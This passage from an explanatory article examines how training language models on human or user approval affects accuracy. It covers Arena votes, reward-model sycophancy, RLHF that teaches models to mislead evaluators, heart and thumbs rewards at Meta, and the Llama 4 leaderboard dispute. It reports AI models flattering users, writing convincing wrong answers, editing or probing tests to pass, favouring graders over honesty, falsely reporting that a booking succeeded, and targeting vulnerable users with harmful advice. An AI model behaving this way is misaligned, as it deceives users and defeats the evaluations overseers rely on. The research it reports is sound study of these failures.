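A buyer who relied on the first ranking would have seen no difference between three models that tied for sixth place but ended up fourth, eleventh and eighteenth.

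Style control may correct too much. An answer that shows its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, and the formula would attribute some of that quality to length. LMSYS acknowledges this and says randomized trials would be needed to settle it. Style control may also correct too little, since it covers only features that someone thought to count.

In April 2025 LMArena tried adding tone and emojis to its correction for length and formatting. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the correction for length and formatting, though, the weights for tone were small (0.029 for very positive, against 0.238 for length), and emojis made almost no difference. Cheerful answers probably won partly because they were longer or came from stronger models. A rival leaderboard run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company,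 also corrects for how long an answer takes to load, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation should help readers judge an answer by showing them where to check it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether people use citations this way. They added a section to LMArena where competing models could search the web, and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. Answers with more citations did better, with a weight of 0.209. On the same assumption about normalization, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an equally strong rival has a 55% chance of winning.

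The researchers had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page cited for it. The weight was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This is what one would expect if voters noticed the citations but seldom opened them.

The result is only a correlation, and some of the irrelevant citations were near misses, such as a page on a closely related subject or one that made a slightly weaker claim. Broader answers may also contain more citations of both kinds. Still, voters who read the sources should have favoured the supporting citations by a wider margin than 0.29 to 0.27.

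Voters cared somewhat about which sites an answer cited. Answers that linked to technical sites, blogs or social media tended to get more votes, and answers that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. After looking at some losing answers, Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question, or out of date for questions about the news. Either would be a sensible reason to vote against an answer. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control to its search ranking by default because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

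### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 that belonged to a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, had mentioned an "experimental chat version" without explaining how it differed from the released model.

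LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The site then tested the version people could download, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. In Meta's defense, the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and the entry had "Experimental" in its name, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. LMArena rewrote its policy afterwards. When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left the company, he told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

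Meta tuned the experimental Maverick for votes and got them. Its ranking fell when LMArena corrected for style and tone, so presentation accounts for at least part of its success. Votes can't show whether it was also less accurate than the public version.

Critics also objected that companies could test many private versions on the site before a release and publicize the best result. Arena replied that this adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. An 11-point lead is small, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. But the calculation covers only the advantage from luck, which new votes remove. If the best private version won because voters like its style, it will keep that advantage with new voters.

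Votes on current models are also biased. In March 2026 the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. By May, Arena had found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. The site added a term to the formula for each bias. In June it launched a separate ranking of AI agents that draws on user behaviour, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to ask again.

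### When people can check

Votes carry some information about quality. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Style seems to matter less when the question has a definite answer. For simple factual questions, the weight for length was 0.156, less than half the 0.334 for all questions. This may be because these answers are easier to check, or because people who want a single fact prefer a short reply.

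Miroyan and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, in the general section of the site, and hid the citations. Over 544 votes the two were about even, with 143 for the version with search, 156 for the other and 245 ties. On factual questions, however, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). This suggests that their preferences partly followed accuracy, but the researchers didn't check the answers, and precise dates and figures from a search can be persuasive in themselves.

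A team can also get ratings that better reflect an answer's errors by having people look for mistakes before they give a score. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked an answer for errors and from people who hadn't. In almost every category, errors and overall scores matched more closely in the first group. Checking first helps only with the mistakes people find, and the same crowdworkers missed most of the factual ones.

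Feedback may help more. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people played 50 rounds of the capital-cities game and learned after each round whether their decision had been right. Half the AI's answers were wrong. When it sounded confident only on right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players soon relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Hedges make an answer less likely to win approval in preference data, but here they helped players recognize wrong answers.

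Another group of players saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and accepted them 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds the AI's wording was reliable again, but these players made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players who had started with an AI that was too hesitant. Each group had only 25 people, and few chatbot users are told after every answer whether it was right.

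## What training on approval does to correctness

When a rater picks a wrong answer because it is longer or sounds more confident, the mistake affects one comparison. RLHF can spread it to answers nobody has rated, because the reward model learns the rater's bias and is then used to train the assistant.

The reward model can also introduce its own errors, because it has to score answers unlike any in its training data. Shapira and colleagues point out that training the assistant on these scores can amplify a bias in them but can't create one.

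How much training on approval amplifies the bias depends on how the assistant behaved before that training. In the idealized form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, developers maximize the score minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

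Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it the other 80%, and the reward model gives 1 point for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At β = 1, agreement rises to 0.2e/(0.2e + 0.8), or 40%, and at β = 2 it rises to 65%. An assistant that started at 1% agreement would reach 2.7% at β = 1 and 7% at β = 2. The same biased reward model therefore adds far more errors on questions where the assistant already gave a mix of right and wrong answers.

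### What Anthropic's raters rewarded

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of bias in the data and reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would prefer an answer, other things being equal.

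Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters preferred an answer, though its exact rank depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Raters also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was modest. The analysis may also overstate the preference for truth, because GPT-4 decided which answers were truthful. If GPT-4 mistook a false answer for a truthful one and the rater preferred it, the analysis would have counted that as a preference for truth.

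A second test used 266 common misconceptions. A user states each misconception and asks for a comment, and the reply either corrects it in a sentence, corrects it with an explanation, or agrees persuasively. To make the agreeing replies as persuasive as possible, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time, probably largely because the bare correction lacked an explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

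Crowdworkers without internet access followed a similar pattern. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so their mistakes probably came from not knowing which argument was right, rather than from being flattered.

### Mixed results from optimization

Sharma and colleagues also measured how optimizing for this reward model's scores affected three kinds of sycophancy:

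- Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to suit the user's suggestion.
- Mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong author of a poem, without correcting it.

The first test used best-of-N selection, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As N rose to 32, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell, while feedback sycophancy rose. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose. Mimicry sycophancy moved in opposite directions even though both methods optimized for the same reward model. The two tests started from different models, and best-of-N only chooses among replies that the original model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

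Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must also have contributed. But a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and the one used for Claude 2 did not.

To estimate how much better the reward model could have done, the researchers used it to score replies from a model they had told to be sycophantic. For each of the hardest misconceptions, they generated 4,096 replies and kept the highest-scoring one, which was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that picked a truthful reply whenever there was one would have picked a sycophantic reply only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic reply above every truthful reply available.

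Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a reward model that seems to have discouraged sycophancy. They compared an assistant's comments on poems when the user liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. Starling-LM, an open model trained with reinforcement learning, commented more positively than it did with no opinion given 70% of the time when the user liked the poem and 7% of the time when the user disliked it. That is very sycophantic, but OpenChat-3.5, the model it started from, was nearly as bad, so reinforcement learning had made only a slight difference.

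Papadatos and Freedman used Starling's reward model for best-of-N selection among OpenChat's replies, and sycophancy clearly fell as N increased. They offer two possible reasons. All the preferences in the reward model's data came from another language model rather than from people, which might have kept out human bias, although that model was itself inclined to sycophancy. Or the reward model may have been too small to learn a preference for agreement.

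They then repeated the test with UltraRM, a larger reward model whose data included human preferences, and sycophancy rose. This result fits both explanations, because UltraRM differs from Starling's reward model in both size and data. The Starling test used only 100 poems, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that optimizing for any reward model makes an assistant more sycophantic.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

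The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalized hedges. Other reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from a public benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. They added a line to each answer stating a confidence score, chosen at random from either the top or the bottom of a scale from 0 to 10.

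When two copies of the same answer differed only in the number stating their confidence, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the reward models favoured the worse answer much more often than they had without the numbers. Because the researchers assigned the numbers, this is direct evidence that stated confidence raises the score regardless of quality.

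Assistants appear to learn to express high confidence from preference training. Leng and colleagues tested two open models before and after this training, using multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The models' confidence scores varied widely before training but clustered near the top of the scale afterward.

It is less clear whether this made the assistants less well calibrated. Leng and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF worsened calibration, but for Llama3-8B, one of the two models they trained themselves, average calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six sets of questions, each with and without step-by-step reasoning).

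On school mathematics problems with reasoning, for instance, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 74% and reduced its calibration error from 44 percentage points to 26. Both before and after RLHF, the calibration error almost equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed to be nearly certain every time. RLHF improved calibration by making the model right more often, but the model's stated confidence remained almost useless for telling which answers were right. Its discrimination score, the measure that Steyvers and colleagues applied to readers' confidence, was about 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

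Leng and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by training it to score high confidence above low confidence on the better answer of each pair, and low above high on the worse one. On the everyday-knowledge questions answered without reasoning, this cut Llama3-8B's calibration error from 17 points with standard RLHF to 12. Its rating on a test of general conversation barely changed (8.05 out of 10, compared with 8.00). So a better assistant doesn't have to be as overconfident. But the model still couldn't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the method relies on existing labels for which answer is better. If raters chose a persuasive wrong answer, the repaired reward model would learn to favour high confidence in it.

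### More approval without more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether approval and correctness diverge. It measured approval and correctness on two tasks, before and after training. In the reading task, a model based on Llama 2 answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or 3,700 words, by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

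The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments or one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators fairly well, since the evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

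Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had the passage but only three minutes, so they had to search it for relevant parts rather than read it all. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their choice. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

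The table shows what changed after training. "Wrong answers approved" covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and source of reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
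| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. After the reading model was trained on judgments of similar arguments, its answers misled evaluators so often that they did worse than chance.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Evaluators of the reading answers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't drive the result.

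Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out what training had changed. Even before training, the reading model invented evidence, some of it irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. One answer about funding for open-access journals included a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong answers were also more internally consistent, whereas the original model's sometimes began with a defense of one option and ended with a defense of the other.

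Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, a program that did so passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. They contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first. Evaluators therefore relied more on simple tests they wrote themselves, which resembled the tests the model had been rewarded for passing.

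As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers only, and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training hadn't rewarded good explanations, and evaluators who found the model's arguments unconvincing often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether the program worked. A team that chose between the two kinds of training by approval would have picked the models that hadn't become more accurate.

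### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. They could not check whether an answer was right, so they could only score how good the argument sounded.

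The model that wrote the answers was also missing information, because the code cut off its prompt after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of a typical passage. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. In their rerun of the original experiment, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

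They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, gave both models the full passage, and had the model reason before answering. Training with the general reward model now raised both the reward and accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. In another run with Llama 3.1 and the shortened passages, accuracy was close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on the choice of model or prompt.

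According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's defence is that human judges in an earlier experiment couldn't see the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on feedback from live users. They question how strong the effect is when developers use paid raters and give the models enough information.

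This criticism makes the reading results much weaker evidence, but it leaves some questions open. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups and had no human evaluators, so they didn't measure whether the repaired model's remaining errors had become more convincing. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the code cut off only about a third of the problems. But the code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. And since the programming reward came from two easy tests, the result is evidence about weak checks in general more than about human ratings.

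### When accuracy suffers

The reward models in the original reading task couldn't compare an argument with the passage, like users who never check an answer (v = 0 in the approval model), so a persuasive argument scored as well as a correct one. Once the reward model could make that comparison, answering correctly became a reliable way to score well, and the same training method that had taught one model to persuade made another much more accurate.

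It also matters whether the assistant can find the right answer. With most of the passage missing, the models could learn to argue better much more easily than they could learn to answer correctly. They may still have been able to become more accurate, since accuracy rose in Wen and colleagues' control run, which rewarded only correct answers. If that run used the same shortened passages, then rewarding persuasion steered the other models away from accuracy they could have achieved.

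Sharma and colleagues' results fit this pattern reasonably well. Their reward model mostly scored truthful responses higher on easy misconceptions but did much worse on hard ones. Feedback sycophancy rose under both kinds of optimization, perhaps because an opinion about a poem has no right answer that could score higher than flattery. Starling is an exception, since its sycophancy fell on this kind of task. The source of the preferences and how much the reward model can learn from them must also matter.

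Approval training is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy on questions that are hard for both the assistant and its judge. This can happen even when average accuracy improves, because the assistant can get better at the many questions its judges can check while its errors on the rest become harder to spot. A team would notice this only by measuring how often people approve wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues' reading questions would be fairly easy for current models, but developers now train models on long tasks where no person reads every step. Judges of this work may see only part of what happened, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error.

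### Models that side with their grader

Much of this newer training uses automated graders, such as tests that run a model's code. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model can learn to pursue the grader's approval for its own sake. Ordinary behaviour can't answer this question, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy either will act the same way.

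The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards something OpenAI's leadership doesn't want. For example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while the leadership wants single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the model followed the leadership, the first copy would use single quotation marks and the second would use double ones. If it followed the grader, the pattern would be reversed.

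They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

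Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then gave it a task it could complete only with that tool. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and the leadership as wanting the opposite. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
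|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise without any documents, so the large change came from teaching it that the grader rewards honesty. This is partly encouraging because the grader's preferences could make the model honest. But its honesty then depended on what it had learned about the grader, even when the documents said the company's leadership wanted something else.

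Højmark and colleagues give a simpler example, which needed no extra training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog. A late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

The researchers checked their method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. They compared each model with a version that hadn't learned to cheat. On one measure, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in the first cheating model, up from 33, and 15 in the second, up from 2. Redwood had independently judged that the first model had developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

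The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the tested versions lacked the safety training a released product would have. They also concern automated graders, so they don't show that the model would learn to persuade human raters. They do suggest that a model may learn to look for whatever its judge rewards, which could carry over to judges not used in training. If so, a model trained with a reward that is accurate on the training tasks might still give wrong answers when a later judge prefers them.

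Evidence on models from 2026 is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Such awareness apparently affected what Claude Fable 5 did, since the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in that model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

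## Thumbs-up and heart reactions as training signals

Chatbot users choose whether to react to an answer and rarely do, whereas paid annotators judge every answer they receive. Companies still want to train on user reactions because they cost almost nothing and come from the people who use the product. OpenAI included thumbs feedback in the training of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and Meta has published two reports on its own attempts to train on user reactions.

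### Predicting hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) argues that ordinary RLHF trains a model to suit paid annotators, who follow researchers' guidelines and often have different priorities from the public. It proposes training on users' own reactions instead, as a practical stand-in for satisfaction.

The researchers chose the heart reaction, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Its meaning is clear, and although users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, Meta had enough traffic to train on them. The researchers also wanted a reaction associated with lasting satisfaction, so they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. Users whose rate of giving hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active, after adjustment for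 how many prompts they had sent and a few other habits. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

This evidence only weakly supports using hearts as a reward. Raising the odds of staying by 8% would move a user's chance of staying from 50% to 51.9%. If the rate counts hearts per reply, a 10-point increase is about a hundred times the average rate. And people who like the chatbot from the start may both give more hearts and stay longer, whatever it says.

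Han and colleagues then trained a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability that a reply will get a heart. It is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that takes as input the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. The training set had a million examples, with hearts oversampled to make up 10% of it. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, even though the user may have been happy with it and not bothered to react.

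P[Love] was good at predicting hearts. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored a reply that got a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. In past A/B tests of ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts.

The P[Love] model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. When the researchers read the replies that received hearts, they found encouraging messages, friendly endings to conversations, and factual answers that users seemed to believe. They concluded that P[Love] would probably help only with tone and style. The model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, and filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped.

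### What training for hearts changed

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), with both rewards learned from annotators' preferences. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

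| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users rather than prompts to versions, and one user can leave many hearts. Allowing for this would widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

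Even the 28% gain is only 0.028 percentage points. If the earlier correlation between hearts and retention were causal, that gain would raise the odds that a user stays by about 0.02%.

The helpfulness score comes from a standard reward model, so its formula can convert score differences into predicted preference rates. The aggressive version's 0.25-point deficit means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Han and colleagues attribute the loss to a limited training budget, because training the model to earn hearts leaves less of that budget for helpfulness. If they are right, adding almost any other goal would also have reduced helpfulness somewhat. Safety violations rose by slightly more than one percentage point in both heart-trained versions.

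Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These changes are roughly what one would expect from a reward that is sensitive to tone but doesn't detect errors.

The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. A pleasant conversation leads to both a goodbye and a heart, but the model could raise its score by saying goodbye without making the conversation more pleasant. It overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as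 many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Han and colleagues classify only the aggressive version as reward hacking. However, in one of their examples, the moderate version answers a greeting with a reply that begins "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." The two versions may differ only in degree.

Repeated goodbyes are absurd enough to notice easily, but unwarranted reassurance could earn hearts without looking odd. The researchers looked for problems with a sentiment classifier and by reading samples by hand, and they acknowledge that these methods lack the coverage to find subtler changes. They limited the damage by lowering the weight on hearts. For later work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They also advise against approving releases on P[Love] alone, without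 separate checks such as those for factuality and safety.

### Why Meta didn't reward thumbs directly

Meta's second report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026), describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement is the product's stated goal, and the team measured it in two ways. Breadth is how regularly the average user engages during the test week, and depth is how much each person who engages at all uses the product. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 improved on the existing model in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

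The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict what users would do, including whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the scores from these two classifiers agreed well with the annotators' preferences and rose from version to version. A team could easily have taken that as permission to train on them. Nie and colleagues decided against it because they had found four biases in the user data:

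- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it when they get a concrete answer. A model trained on thumbs would learn to give a wordy answer instead of asking what the user meant.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, good wishes and flattery are common.
- The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can therefore predict the click from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
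- The classifiers gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had sounded earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

The heart experiment had already produced the behaviour expected from the first two biases, with fewer follow-up questions and more goodbyes. The other two, conversation type and the user's earlier mood, are the same for every possible reply to a given message, so they don't help a model choose the better one. But they do help a classifier predict clicks across different conversations, which makes it seem better at judging replies than it is. P[Love]'s 85% may be inflated in this way. Its correlation of 0.95 with past A/B tests is more convincing, because every version answered the same prompts.

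Nie and colleagues therefore used the thumbs and continuation classifiers only to help select training examples. The model generated several replies to a message, and the classifiers' scores helped determine which one it would learn from. This method uses the same information but gives the model less opportunity to find replies that exploit the classifiers' mistakes.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

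A reward based mainly on annotators' preferences can go wrong too. Before releasing a new version, Meta used reward models to compare its replies with those of the previous version. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on messages from users, but only 43.7% on messages from internal testers. When Meta tested it with the public, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%.

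Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed version 12 towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably, an example of extremal Goodhart. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, keep the win rate below 65% and aim for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement went up again.

A ceiling on the score is an unusual rule because it makes a very high score a reason to distrust a version. The 65% ceiling is based on one failure and a handful of successes. Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and training data after version 12 to reduce emojis, so the ceiling may not fully explain the recovery. The ceiling also protects engagement rather than accuracy, so a version that kept people talking by flattering them would pass if its win rate was 60%.

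Nie and colleagues found that correcting a reward model doesn't always remove an unwanted behavior. In one experiment, they stripped all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They think the model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

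The character model was also weaker than its parent, Llama 3.1 70B, on standard tests. Version 7 scored 50.5% on difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the parent, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. Thumb reactions probably didn't cause the gap, because they were never the main reward and version 7 came before the public launch. Training a model for social chat may weaken skills that social chat doesn't use.

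### Simulated users who reward harm

The side effects in Meta's reports are mostly irritating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to do serious harm. Testing this on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical, so the researchers had other language models play the users. The model in training was mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the updated model.

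They built four settings in which at least some users reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earns a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after the user tries it | To leave out the risks |
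| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well almost all the time, except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

As in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error, users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, so they gave a thumbs-up to a false report of success.

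Not everyone in a therapy-style conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixed population in which only a minority responded well to harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The minority's background information suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. But the result held when the researchers removed that hint, so other differences were enough for the model to tell the groups apart.

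The model treated the groups differently because doing so earned the highest possible reward. Good advice got the most approval from 98% of users, while bad advice got the most from the vulnerable 2%. Because vulnerable users are so rare, the problem is also hard to find. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the harmful behavior too. Models trained only on users who rewarded harm often scored no worse than the original model, and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original. Reading a targeting model's reasoning didn't help much either, because when it reasoned before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

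### Which safeguards worked

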